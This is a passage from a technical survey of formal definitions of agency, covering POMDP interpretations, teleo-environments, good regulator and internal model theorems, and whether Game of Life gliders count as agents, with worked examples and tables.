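Then the machine receives observation 2, which has a probability of 0.1 in hidden state 1 and 0.6 in hidden state 2. Bayes' rule gives

(0.425 × 0.1) / (0.425 × 0.1 + 0.575 × 0.6) = 0.110

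The machine applies its rule for this case, m′ = 12/(40 − 5m) − 1/5, instead of carrying out these steps. The rule also gives 0.110, which is below the threshold, so the machine switches to action 1.

| Belief in state 1 | Action | Observation | New belief | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0.110 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.624 | 2 |
| 0.624 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 0.110 | 1 | 1 | 0.226 | 2 |
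| 0.110 | 1 | 2 | 0.637 | 2 |

Observation 2 changes the machine's action when its belief was 0.25 but not when it was 0.624, so an observer who saw only inputs and outputs would need to know the history to predict what the machine does.

Biehl and Virgo rely on Sondik for the proof that this policy is optimal. They present the amounts as rewards, but the amounts make sense only as costs, which is what the title of Sondik's paper calls them. When the hidden state is certain to be 1, action 1 yields 4 and action 2 yields 0, yet the machine takes action 2. The machine never receives these amounts as inputs, because they are part of the interpretation, as the hidden states are.

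*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* defines an agent as a system together with a POMDP that it solves. Biehl and Virgo present this as one possible definition and do not claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs and goals. A person who reasons badly would not meet the definition under the POMDP that describes their real aims, but might meet it under a more unusual POMDP.

### Teleo-environments: goals read from behaviour alone

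McGregor and colleagues consider how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs and ignore its internal states. An observer pairs this behaviour with a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that receives the system's actions and returns its sensory inputs. At each step the environment may also produce a success signal, which the system cannot sense. The behaviour is optimal if no other behaviour has a higher probability of producing at least one success signal. If it is optimal, the observer may attribute to the system the belief that it is in this environment and the goal of succeeding there.

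The attributed beliefs have to change as the system acts and senses, and the theory departs from ordinary Bayesian updating in how they change. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. At the first step, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters room X, and otherwise fails and enters room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart. In X, action A would bring another success, but in Y only action B brings success. Ordinary updating gives X a probability of 0.9, which favours A. However, A leaves the chance of at least one success at 0.9, while B raises it to 1. An optimal system therefore acts as if it were certain that it was in room Y.

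McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering". The observer updates the attributed belief on the system's actions, its inputs and the assumption that it has not succeeded, even though it may have. McGregor and colleagues prove in their companion paper that if a behaviour is optimal for a teleo-environment, the rest of that behaviour after any possible sequence of actions and inputs is optimal for the teleo-environment updated in this way.

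The observer can also restore ordinary updating by choosing a different attribution. Every teleo-environment has a truncated version in which success can happen only once, and the same behaviours are optimal in both. In the truncated example, the system still gives room X a probability of 0.9, but nothing it does there can bring success, so action B is the best choice without the system having to assume that the first step failed.

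### Every system has an interpretation

In the simplest teleo-environment, which McGregor and colleagues call the "doom" environment, success never occurs. Every behaviour has the same success probability, 0, so every behaviour is optimal, including that of a stone or a random-number generator. Every system therefore has at least a trivial interpretation, just as every behaviour is optimal when the reward is always zero.

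A stricter requirement is that the behaviour be the only optimal one, so that the goal and the believed environment specify exactly what the system does. Random behaviour can never meet this requirement if all behaviours are available for comparison, because it is a mixture of other behaviours. Its success probability is an average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well.

The theorem that challenges Orseau and colleagues' method also shows that every deterministic behaviour meets this condition. In the proof's environment, a system has a ¾ chance of success at each step until it first departs from the specified behaviour. A system that never departs eventually succeeds with probability 1. One that always departs at its third action has three chances to succeed first, so it fails with probability (¼)³ = 1/64. Any departure that could occur leaves some chance of failure,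 so only the specified behaviour is certain to succeed.

The results change when systems have limited abilities. Suppose a driver with no memory is on a motorway with identical exits and wants to leave at the second one. No fixed choice works, because a driver who always continues never leaves and one who always turns leaves at the first exit. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of leaving at the second is p(1 − p), which peaks at ¼ when p = ½. This random behaviour is the only optimal one for a driver without memory. A driver who could remember whether they had already passed an exit could succeed every time.

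The beliefs attributed to the forgetful driver cannot update by value-laden filtering. After passing the first exit, a driver who had updated correctly would turn at the next exit, but the forgetful driver still turns only half the time. McGregor and colleagues prove that such updating is still possible for some limited classes of system, roughly those whose members can switch from one permitted behaviour to another partway through without leaving the class.

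A teleo-environment also cannot distinguish between beliefs that describe the same situation in different ways. For example, a person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Such differences might explain the pattern of a system's delays and mistakes. As McGregor and colleagues acknowledge, attributing a teleo-environment to a system means that the system behaves consistently with certain beliefs, and leaves open whether it reasons with them.

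### Consistency and predictive gain

Orseau and colleagues test for predictive gain, whereas Biehl and Virgo test whether an interpretation is consistent with a mechanism that the observer already knows. The counter of heads and tails passes only the second test. Anyone who knows its rule can predict its next state from the next toss with certainty, so interpreting it as a judge of coins doesn't improve predictions, but that interpretation is still consistent with the rule. Similarly, Nozick's Martians, who can predict people from physics alone, could still work out which interpretations fit people.

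The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. If the counter misses one head in a million, the two-coin reading still predicts almost everything it does. But the mere possibility of a miss violates the equation, which would require the same belief whether the counter registered the head or missed it.

Testing for consistency requires no weighted lists of goals and mechanical rules, and two observers who propose the same interpretation of the same machine must reach the same answer. However, they need to know the machine's complete dynamics, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. For example, a biologist can film a bacterium long before anyone can write down how each of its internal states responds to each chemical. The test also gives only a yes or no answer, so it cannot show that the two-coin interpretation is better than a trivial one. A measure of predictive gain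 could help choose among the consistent interpretations, so the two tests are partly complementary.

### Why the theory is relational

Baltieri places interpretation maps in the relational family, and the definitions support this. A reasoner is a machine together with an interpretation, and an agent is a system together with a POMDP. Neither word applies to the machine alone, just as a person is "taller" only in comparison with someone else. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) and *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) both use belief maps without probabilities. According to the first paper, the choice of map "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself".

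Here, whether an interpretation fits a system does not depend on the observer. Observers can differ only over which fitting interpretation to adopt, whereas in Orseau and colleagues' method the choice of goals affects the result.

The theory leaves much of the three requirements of 2009 to that choice. It takes the system's boundary as given, and Biehl and Virgo note that finding a candidate system within a larger world would need a separate definition. The norm comes from the POMDP, so a bacterium's need for food counts no more than any other goal that fits its behaviour. Action can also exist only in the interpretation, since a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its states influence the hidden world, although it affects nothing in the real one.

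## Coupled systems and regulation: agency in the fit between a system and its environment

Biehl and Virgo's definition allows an observer to interpret a system as acting in an imaginary environment, whereas Randall Beer studies systems in the environments they actually inhabit. Since the 1990s, Beer has described an agent's brain, body and environment as three dynamical systems that continually affect one another. The agent's behaviour is a path through their joint states, so it doesn't come from the brain alone.

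Beer calls a successful relation between an agent and its environment "adaptive fit". Baltieri quotes a 2008 definition in which an animal fits its environment only as long as it keeps its trajectory, despite disturbances, within a "constraint volume", the region of states in which the animal exists. For example, a mouse stays in this region by keeping warm and fed when the weather changes, and dies outside it.

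### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses a simulated agent that moves left or right while circles and diamonds fall towards it one at a time. Seven rays, spread over 30 degrees, measure the distance to the object. The agent's nervous system has seven sensory neurons, two motor neurons and five neurons in between. An evolutionary algorithm favoured networks that left the agent close to circles and far from diamonds. Seven of 14 evolutionary runs produced agents that scored above 90%, and the best agent scored 97% over 10,000 random trials.

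The best agent first centres itself under the object and then scans back and forth. If the object is a circle, the movements shrink until the agent is underneath it, but if it is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. However, the agent catches a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because the agent and the scene are both symmetrical and nothing pushes the agent to either side.

Beer found no circle or corner detectors in the network and no clear neural counterpart of a decision. The agent was sensitive to an object's width, but no combination of the middle neurons appeared to represent it. These neurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial, and Beer concluded that their activity mattered because of how it shaped the agent's movements and its responses to later inputs.

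The network has internal states, so it can respond differently to the same input depending on what happened earlier. Beer does not count this as representation, since physical systems in general have internal states. He accepts some truth in the objection that the agent has little need to represent the object because it is always in view. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on the study, Clark calls the analysis a "tour de force" but notes that such behaviour seems, on the surface, to suit more traditional explanations.

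Baltieri objects that Beer never formalised adaptive fit. The definition does not specify how to find the constraint volume, from which states the agent must be able to stay in it, or which disturbances it must withstand. Other things may also fit their environments, such as a stone that remains a stone through wind and rain. Baltieri also suspects that Beer assumes from the start that the system is an agent.

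Baltieri planned to fill the gap with theorems about control. Several of them conclude that anything that keeps variables steady against disturbances must contain, have or be a model of its environment. He proposed calling a system a "proto-agent" if its brain and environment were both physically connected to its body and a map linked the brain to the environment. This seems to conflict with Beer's findings, though that depends on what "model" means.

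### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The best-known of these theorems is from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). One of their examples of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's flight and the wind belong to the system S, the hunter's aim is the response R, and S and R together determine the outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible.

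Suppose an optimal hunter sometimes responds to the same flight path with different aims that lead to two different outcomes. If the outcomes have overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. By choosing the first aim more often, the hunter could change the probabilities to, for example, 0.7 and 0.3, which would lower the entropy to 0.88 bits, so the hunter was not optimal. Every aim an optimal hunter uses for a given path must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the hunter can keep one aim per path and drop the rest. The simplest optimal regulator is then a function h from states of the system to responses, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

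They acknowledge that an optimal regulator that varies its responses needlessly is not a model in this sense. But even the simplest optimal regulator may reveal nothing about the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that h can be constant, giving the same response to every state. If the outcome depends only on the response, such a regulator produces outcomes with an entropy of 0 and counts as a model of any system. Low entropy also measures consistency rather than success, so the outcomes of a hunter who always misses have an entropy of 0 too.

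Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's exact state, so a device that merely copied this state as its response could count as a model. If the regulator instead receives data that determine the state, the theorem still holds in a weaker form. The regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state and then responded to it, but it need not do this internally.

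Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives information in two parts and has to keep something from the first until the second arrives. The second part determines which decision the regulator faces. Suppose the possible decisions are so varied that any difference in what the first part reveals about the system matters for at least one of them. Then an optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must store exactly the probabilities of the system's states given the first part. Beer's agent always faces the same kind of decision, so this argument does not require it to store so much.

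### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a related result, the internal model principle, which dates from the 1970s. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, by Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and Virgo (2025), restates a version by Hepburn and Wonham and lists its assumptions. Here a model is a simplified copy that keeps pace with the original. For systems without inputs, M models X if a function μ assigns a state of M to every state of X, makes use of all of M's states, and satisfies

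μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x)

One can therefore let X take a step and then simplify, or simplify and then let M take a step, with the same result.

One example is a heater in a room where day and night alternate, one step each. The room will be comfortable at the next step if the heater is on at night or off by day, cold if it is off at night, and hot if it is on by day. The heater switches on after sensing a cold room, off after sensing a hot one, and to the opposite state after sensing a comfortable one. In control theory, the room is the "plant", the thing under control, and the heater is the controller.

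| Assumption | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plant responds to the environment and the controller, the controller responds to the plant, and nothing affects the environment | Day and night alternate whatever happens in the room |
| 2 | From any starting state, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there | After at most four steps, the room is comfortable for good |
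| 3 | From then on, the controller's changes do not depend on the plant | The heater simply alternates between on and off |
| 4 | Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system | At night the room is comfortable with the heater on, and by day it is comfortable with the heater off |

Under the first three assumptions, the controller models the whole system, which consists of the environment, the plant and the controller itself. This is a weak result, because the function μ keeps only the controller's part of each state of the whole system. Any part that runs by itself like the controller, such as a clock on the wall, would also model the whole. Baltieri's team calls a model trivial if the rest of the system runs independently of it, so that knowing the model's state reveals nothing about the rest.

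Adding the fourth assumption means that the controller also models the environment alone. In the example, night corresponds to "on" and day to "off", and the heater switches as day and night alternate. This is Hepburn and Wonham's version of the principle, and it is closer to what people usually mean by an internal model.

However, Baltieri's team considers the fourth assumption very strong and hard to motivate in practice. Suppose the heater also has a switch that does nothing and stays where it was left. The heater controls the room as well as before, but at night the whole system can now be in either of two states, one for each position of the switch. The time of day no longer determines the heater's complete state, so there is no map from the environment to the controller. Good control therefore does not require the fourth assumption.

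The third assumption is also restrictive. It suits a controller that corrects errors until none remain and then runs on a schedule. But an ordinary thermostat keeps responding to the temperature, as does any controller that has to hold a noisy system within a margin of error. In a March 2023 slide, Baltieri had already called this a "HUGE assumption" that made him question the whole framework.

The 2025 paper also connects these models with interpretation maps. The function μ, read backwards, assigns to each state of the controller the set of outside states that correspond to it, and one can treat this set as a belief. The heater's "on" state then stands for the belief that it is night. Baltieri's team proves that such beliefs always update consistently, but only in a simple way that ignores every observation. The result therefore applies better to a timer than to an animal that has to keep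 observing its surroundings.

### A theorem for every regulator

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, by the same four researchers, drops the third and fourth assumptions and lets the agent see only part of its environment. The agent is a Moore machine with states x, and the environment has states y. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the agent changes its state in response.

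The observer chooses a good set G, the combinations of x and y that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R, called the regulating set, such that a system that starts in R never leaves it.

For example, suppose a room can be at 18, 19, 20 or 21 degrees. The temperature rises by a degree when the heater is on and falls by a degree when it is off, but always stays within this range. The sensor reads "low" at 18 or 19 and "high" at 20 or 21, and the thermostat turns the heater on after a low reading and off after a high one. If the observer wants the room at 19 or 20 degrees, four combinations are good.

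| Present state | Next state | Still good? |
|---|---|---|
| On, 19 degrees | Off, 20 degrees | Yes |
| Off, 20 degrees | On, 19 degrees | Yes |
| On, 20 degrees | Off, 21 degrees | No |
| Off, 19 degrees | On, 18 degrees | No |

The combinations in the first two rows lead to each other, so they form a regulating set, and the thermostat is a good regulator. The other two are in G but lead out of it.

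Two maps turn these sets into beliefs and goals:

ψ(x) = all y for which (x, y) is in R
φ(x) = all y for which (x, y) is in G

The belief map ψ gives the states of the environment that the agent supposedly considers possible when it is in state x. The normative map φ gives the states that would satisfy its goal. For the thermostat, ψ gives a room temperature of 19 degrees when it is on and 20 when it is off, and φ gives 19 or 20 in both states.

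The beliefs have to update correctly. The agent's action would take each environment state it considers possible to a new state, and the belief in the agent's next state must include all of these new states that are consistent with the reading it receives. Suppose the thermostat is on and its belief is that the room is at 19 degrees. Heating takes the room to 20 and produces a high reading, so the thermostat switches off. The belief in the off state is 20 degrees, as required.

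Virgo's team proves that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs according to which its goal is always met. The proof matches the three properties of R with three properties of the maps:

- The system never leaves R exactly when the beliefs update correctly. If (x, y) is in R, then y is one of the states the agent considers possible. One step later the combination is (x′, y′). It is in R exactly when y′ is among the states the agent now considers possible.
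- R contains at least one combination exactly when the agent has at least one state in which it considers something possible.
- R lies within G exactly when every state the agent considers possible also satisfies its goal.

The agent doesn't need a separate part that serves as the model, since its beliefs are only another way of describing R. These beliefs also depend on the observer's choices. An observer who also accepts 18 degrees can choose a larger regulating set, in which "on" stands for 18 or 19 degrees and "off" for 18, 19 or 20. Under this interpretation, the thermostat's beliefs sometimes lose information. If it is on and then gets a low reading, the room must be at 19, but the belief in the thermostat's new state is still 18 or 19. The theorem allows this loss, but it doesn't allow a belief to become more precise than the evidence supports.

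The theorem attributes to the agent a correct model of an environment in which it can succeed. This makes it less permissive than Biehl and Virgo's definition, which allows the agent's supposed beliefs to be false and so can count a wrongly wired thermostat as optimal. A thermostat that turned the heater on after a high reading would end up with the heater either on at 21 degrees or off at 18, so it could not keep the room at 19 or 20. Under the theorem, it would still be a good regulator for an observer who wanted the room at 18 or 21.

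### How much of adaptive fit the theorem captures

The good set, G, can represent Beer's constraint volume, and the regulating set contains starting points from which the agent stays inside G. G can include conditions on the agent itself, such as a healthy body temperature. An observer can therefore interpret an animal that regulates its own body as having beliefs about its surroundings, even if the observer's chosen goal does not refer to those surroundings. Virgo's team suggests that one might derive the goal from biology by letting G contain all the states in which the system still exists.

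Beer's definition requires an animal to withstand disturbances, but this theory is deterministic, so the observer has to include any disturbance in the model of the environment. For example, the observer cannot tell from a regulating set for the thermostat what happens if somebody opens a window, unless the model of the room includes the window and when it opens.

The theory also requires a regulator to succeed forever, whereas Beer's animal fits its environment only as long as it survives. Taken literally, the theory implies that no mortal organism is a good regulator of its own survival. An observer can avoid this result by adding a clock to the environment and counting every state after a certain time as good, but must then choose how long the organism has to survive.

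### The doorstop and the detective

The theorem covers every regulator because it allows some models to be trivial. Virgo's team gives the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open just by being there. The doorstop has only one state, so its belief is always that the world is somewhere in R. Since the world never leaves R, this belief never needs correcting. The doorstop therefore counts as having a model, and that model can be as complicated as the world around the door, even though the doorstop's state never changes.

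A detective starts with many suspects and rules them out one by one while questioning witnesses. Different clues put the detective into different states, with different beliefs about who committed the crime, and these beliefs determine where the detective looks next. The interpretation is not trivial, because success depends on feedback in both directions between the detective and the world.

Beer's agent may lie between the doorstop and the detective. In a version of the simulation with discrete time steps, one can count a trial as successful if the agent catches a circle or avoids a diamond, and build R from the states that lead to success. Each state of the network then stands for a set of object shapes and positions. An observer can call this set a belief even though no neuron detects corners, so Beer's findings do not contradict the theorem. Beer also noted that different inputs can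 put the network into the same state, which is consistent with the theorem because a belief here can include several possibilities. But if most states of the network ruled out very little, the agent's model would be closer to the doorstop's.

Nobody has yet turned this contrast into a measure. Virgo's team writes only that there is much more to say about how "intertwined" a system is with its environment. It would not be enough to test whether the belief changes with the agent's state, as the thermostat's does and the doorstop's does not, because a weathervane would pass this test without affecting the wind at all. Suppose an observer wants the vane to point into a steady wind. The state "pointing north" then stands for the belief that the wind comes from the north, and "pointing south" for the belief that it comes from the south, so the vane's beliefs change with its state. A better measure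 would also have to include the effects of the agent's actions, and Baltieri lists the lack of any account of causality as one limitation of his own relational approach.

### Recovering a model from what an agent can do

Richens and colleagues avoid trivial models by considering agents that can pursue many goals. Each agent takes a goal as input and chooses actions to achieve it. It must achieve every goal up to a certain complexity at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that one can then recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

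Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with an unknown probability. An agent can succeed either by pressing button A and then opening the door at most k times in ten pushes, or by pressing button B and then opening it more than k times. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore presses B when k is 6 and A when k is 7. An experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7, without watching the door.

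If P is the true probability of a transition and n is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, the error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the error bound is about 0.07. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that one can recover nothing about these probabilities from an optimal agent whose goals all concern the next step.

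They tested the method on an agent trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every level of training, the agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the environment's full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the guarantee requires δ to be below ½ and is less precise. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) instead treats the world and its regulator as two interacting computer programs. If regulation means keeping the outcome simple enough for a short program to produce, the two programs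 must share information.

Unlike the doorstop's beliefs, which the observer chooses, the probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover are facts about the real environment. The theorem shows what a versatile agent must have learned, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. It also applies only to systems that accept many different goals, so it cannot be used to decide whether single-task systems such as the doorstop, the thermostat and Beer's agent are agents.

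## Is a glider in the Game of Life an agent?

People designed or evolved the thermostat, the doorstop and Beer's circle-catcher to do a job, but a glider can form by itself in the Game of Life, a simulated world that John Conway invented in 1970. It then travels in a straight line until it hits something. Anyone can work out exactly what a glider will do in any situation, so it is useful for comparing the definitions.

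The Game of Life runs on an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead. All cells update at the same time, and each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. These rules produce the following sequence, shown in a fixed window of 16 cells.

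| Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ○●○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ |
| ○○●○ | ●○●○ | ○○●○ | ○●○○ | ○○●○ |
| ●●●○ | ○●●○ | ●○●○ | ○○●● | ○○○● |
| ○○○○ | ○●○○ | ○●●○ | ○●●○ | ○●●● |

At step 4 the original shape is back, one cell down and one to the right. At every step, two of the five live cells die and two dead cells come alive. By step 8, none of the original five is live. The shapes at steps 0 and 2 are mirror images of each other, as are those at steps 1 and 3, so the glider has two basic forms, which Beer calls the wedge (steps 0 and 2) and the rocket (steps 1 and 3).

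### What a glider survives

Beer treats the glider as a minimal case of autopoiesis, or self-production. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used this term for systems that, like a living cell, keep producing the parts and processes that sustain them. Beer sketched the idea in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* and developed it in a 2014 study. He includes the dead cells around the five live ones as the glider's boundary, because the live cells produce the next phase only if those surrounding cells are dead. The glider then has 22 cells, 5 live and 17 dead, and 16 possible states, counting rotations and mirror images.

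Another 24 cells touch this boundary, with 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible combinations of live and dead cells. Beer calculated the next step for a wedge and for a rocket in each of these surroundings.

| Effect after one step | Surroundings, for a wedge | Surroundings, for a rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as if the grid were empty | 8,320 | 15,456 |
| Keeps its direction but stays in the same form | 21,112 | 0 |
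| Reverses direction | 43,008 | 0 |
| Turns onto a neighbouring diagonal | 0 | 7,040 |
| No longer exists | 16,704,776 | 16,754,720 |

The surroundings destroy the wedge in 99.57% of cases and the rocket in 99.87%. (Baltieri's slides give about 95% for the wedge, which is too low.) The remaining cases make up the glider's "cognitive domain", Maturana and Varela's term for all the interactions a system can undergo without losing its identity. In their sense, a system "knows" a state of its surroundings if that state changes it without destroying it. Beer found six classes of survivable surroundings, and all surroundings in a class put the glider into the same next state.

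How its surroundings affect a glider also depends on the glider's form. All the surroundings that keep a wedge in wedge form destroy a rocket. Changing a glider's course without destroying it takes live cells in at least two separate places, so two gliders alone on a grid never turn each other. Either they pass unaffected or at least one disintegrates.

Beer imposed these surroundings for one step only. When he let them develop by the rules of the game on an otherwise empty grid, few gliders lasted. Of the 72,440 surroundings in which a wedge survives the first step, it survives the second in 4,458 and lasts beyond the tenth in 2,241. Surroundings in the same class can also develop differently, and in three examples from one class the glider survives for one step, three steps and indefinitely. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) derived every possible life of a glider on sufficiently small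 grids. In *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean automata*, Gaul (2024) extended the analysis to rules with larger neighbourhoods and to continuous space.

Researchers disagree about whether this is self-production. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that the glider meets both of Maturana and Varela's conditions, one about closed processes and one about a self-made boundary. So do the block, a square of four live cells that never changes, and the blinker, a bar of three that flips between horizontal and vertical. *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) objects that such a boundary, unlike a cell wall, does not hold the pattern together or protect it. Beer's counts support this objection. *Resilient Life* (2020), which disturbed many self-producing patterns, also found that resilience is rare.

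Ezequiel Di Paolo's objection about norms is that self-production distinguishes surviving from disintegrating, but an organism also regulates itself according to whether things are going better or worse. Beer replies that the disturbances a glider survives leave it in different states, which are vulnerable to different things later, and that this already gives its situation different values. A glider does survive in more surroundings as a wedge than as a rocket. But it changes form by the same rule whether or not the new form is safer, so its changing chances of survival look more like luck than regulation.

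### Keeping track of a pattern that changes its cells

A glider cannot be a fixed set of cells, because it soon moves off them. *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani) gives three reasons why agents are hard to track: organisms exchange their matter, they move, and they could have been somewhere else if the world had started differently. The paper proposes looking for patterns spread over space and time. A pattern specifies the values of certain cells at certain steps, so a glider's whole journey can be one pattern.

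A pattern counts as a single thing if all its parts make one another more probable. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, calls the measure complete local integration:

CLI(x) = min over π of log₂ [ p(x) / Π p(x_b) ]

Here p(x) is the probability that the whole pattern x occurs, given some distribution over starting states. The division π splits the pattern into two or more parts x_b, and the product multiplies their separate probabilities. The pattern is integrated if every division gives a positive value.

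Two coins that lie undisturbed on separate tables show how this works. The pattern "the first coin shows heads now and at the next step" has probability ½, and each half of it also has probability ½, so the value is log₂ (½ / ¼) = 1 bit. A pattern that covers both coins can be split into one part per coin. The whole has probability ¼, and the probabilities of the parts also multiply to ¼, so the value is 0. This measure therefore counts the coins as two things, whereas Krakauer and colleagues' A* favours the pair.

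Suppose that a glider appears in a certain phase at a certain place in one history out of 1,000, that the next phase is equally rare one step later, and that it follows in nine-tenths of the histories containing the first. Dividing the pattern between the two steps gives log₂ (0.0009 / 0.000001) = 9.8 bits. Dividing the glider into left and right halves should also give a positive value, if one half rarely appears without the other.

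Biehl and his colleagues tested the idea on a 4-by-4 grid with opposite edges joined, where all 65,536 starting states were equally likely. They looked at steps 8 to 10 and calculated the value only for the division into single cells. A positive value for this division is necessary but not sufficient for integration.

| Pattern over three steps | Value |
|---|---|
| Whole grid, always empty | 4.9 |
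| Whole grid, two highest-scoring histories | 81.9 and 85.4 |
| Moving pattern, lowest-scoring choice of 14 cells per step | 32.5 |
| Moving pattern, highest-scoring choice of 14 cells per step | 54.4 |
| Same cells after the starting state moves down by one | 39.8 |
| Cells moved down by one as well | 54.4 |

The highest-scoring cells change from step to step along with the moving pattern, and they shift when the starting state shifts, as they should in a method for tracking an agent. But the experiment did not pick out a glider, and Beer's 22-cell glider would not fit on a 16-cell grid. Biehl and colleagues call the results inconclusive for structures relevant to agents. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani later published the measure in full in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (2017). The worked examples in the thesis are chains of two variables.

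Evaluating whole histories could help track gliders through collisions. Biehl points out that a method that finds gliders separately at each time step cannot determine whether a glider leaving a collision is the same as one that entered it. But integration alone does not make something an agent, since a soap bubble is integrated too. The thesis also defines action and perception, but not the pursuit of goals.

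In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani say that a pattern acts if another pattern could have filled the same cells in the same surroundings and continued differently. The surroundings alone would then not be enough to predict which would happen. By this definition, a glider with Beer's boundary acts. The rocket at step 1 covers the same 22 cells as a wedge that travels up and to the right, so the same empty surroundings could contain either. If only the five live cells belong to the glider, it does not act, because any pattern with those five cells live and the same surroundings is the same glider. Even with the larger boundary, this is a weak sense of action, because the alternative is something a different glider would have done.

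### How much the surroundings leave open

Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, tried to measure how far a pattern determines its own next state. They began with a single cell, whose eight neighbours have 256 possible arrangements. Whatever its current state, the cell will be live next in the 56 arrangements with exactly three live neighbours and dead in 172 others. Its own state matters only in the remaining 28, which have exactly two live neighbours and leave the cell unchanged. They call the cell "underdetermined" by its surroundings in these 28 cases and assign them the maximum entropy, 1 bit, while all other cases have an entropy of 0.

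They then examined several small patterns, including both forms of the glider, in all their possible surroundings. For each change from one pattern to another, they looked for cases in which a different pattern in the same surroundings would have offered an alternative. They found one alternative to the glider's change from its first form to its second, which accounted for 32 of 32,800 cases and gave an entropy of 0.011 bits. The change back gave 0.065 bits. By this measure, the surroundings almost completely determine the glider's normal cycle.

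Their most positive claim is about another pattern, an L shape that turns into a blinker. They present this as the only case in which a pattern's own influence outweighs that of its surroundings, but their tables don't support the claim. The L fails the comparison given in the 2024 text when the entropies come from the July 2025 revision, with 1.352 bits against 1.544. One form of the glider passes, with 1.340 against 1.271, but only when it turns into a different pattern and is no longer a glider. The calculations also treat all surroundings as equally likely, although much of a typical grid soon becomes empty. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands do not conclude that any of these patterns is an agent, and they regard self-determination as necessary for agency but not sufficient.

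### Prediction-based verdicts

The verdicts from this point on are derivations from the definitions, except where a source is named.

Orseau and colleagues' comparison depends on which devices the observer considers. Suppose the observer records the glider's direction over ten cycles of four steps. The glider takes the same one of four possible diagonals each time, so the figures for the triangle in the corridor apply. With four goals, one far along each diagonal, the probability that the glider is an agent is 0.87, but it falls to 0.18 if the observer gives a tenth of the device weight to the rule "keep going the same way".

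An observer who knows the game has an even better device, a short program that applies the rules. A cell has two states and between zero and eight live neighbours, so all the rules fit in a table of 18 bits. The program predicts the glider perfectly in all of Beer's surroundings, including those that destroy it. *Emergence Explained* similarly describes gliders as a by-product of rules that only turn single cells on and off, with no "glider algorithm" among them. Since the predictions are already perfect, adding a goal of travelling down and to the right cannot improve them, and the verdict is that the glider is a device.

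Friston's derivation does not apply to a glider in the Game of Life, because it assumes random noise and a steady state. The Game of Life has no noise, and a lone glider on an unlimited grid never returns to an earlier position. On a finite grid with joined edges, the glider does return, so we can calculate how often each state occurs. But a fixed ring of cells is still not a Markov blanket, because the inside and outside are not independent given the state of the ring. When every cell in the ring is dead, the glider could be on either side, so finding it inside would show that the outside is empty.

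Beck and Ramstead's version, which conditions on whole histories, does apply. No cell affects another more than one cell away in a single step, so no cell in a band two cells thick has direct contact with both the inside and the outside. If the two sides start in independent states, their histories are independent given the band's complete history. But the same is true of a band around any patch of the grid, including an empty one, so the blanket does not single out the glider. Biehl and colleagues had already questioned whether Friston's 2013 method could follow a moving agent through a medium in which each place always has the same neighbours.

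Whether the glider is an individual in Krakauer and colleagues' sense depends on whether the observer's frame moves. On a 100-by-100 grid with joined edges, a glider returns to its starting state after 400 steps. If the observer doesn't know which step the glider has reached, the present state of a fixed cell on its main diagonal, which is live for 5 of the 400 steps, provides only 0.04 bits about the cell's next state. For the whole grid, this quantity, A*, is log₂ 400 = 8.64 bits. A search among fixed sets of cells would therefore pick out the whole grid over any part of it.

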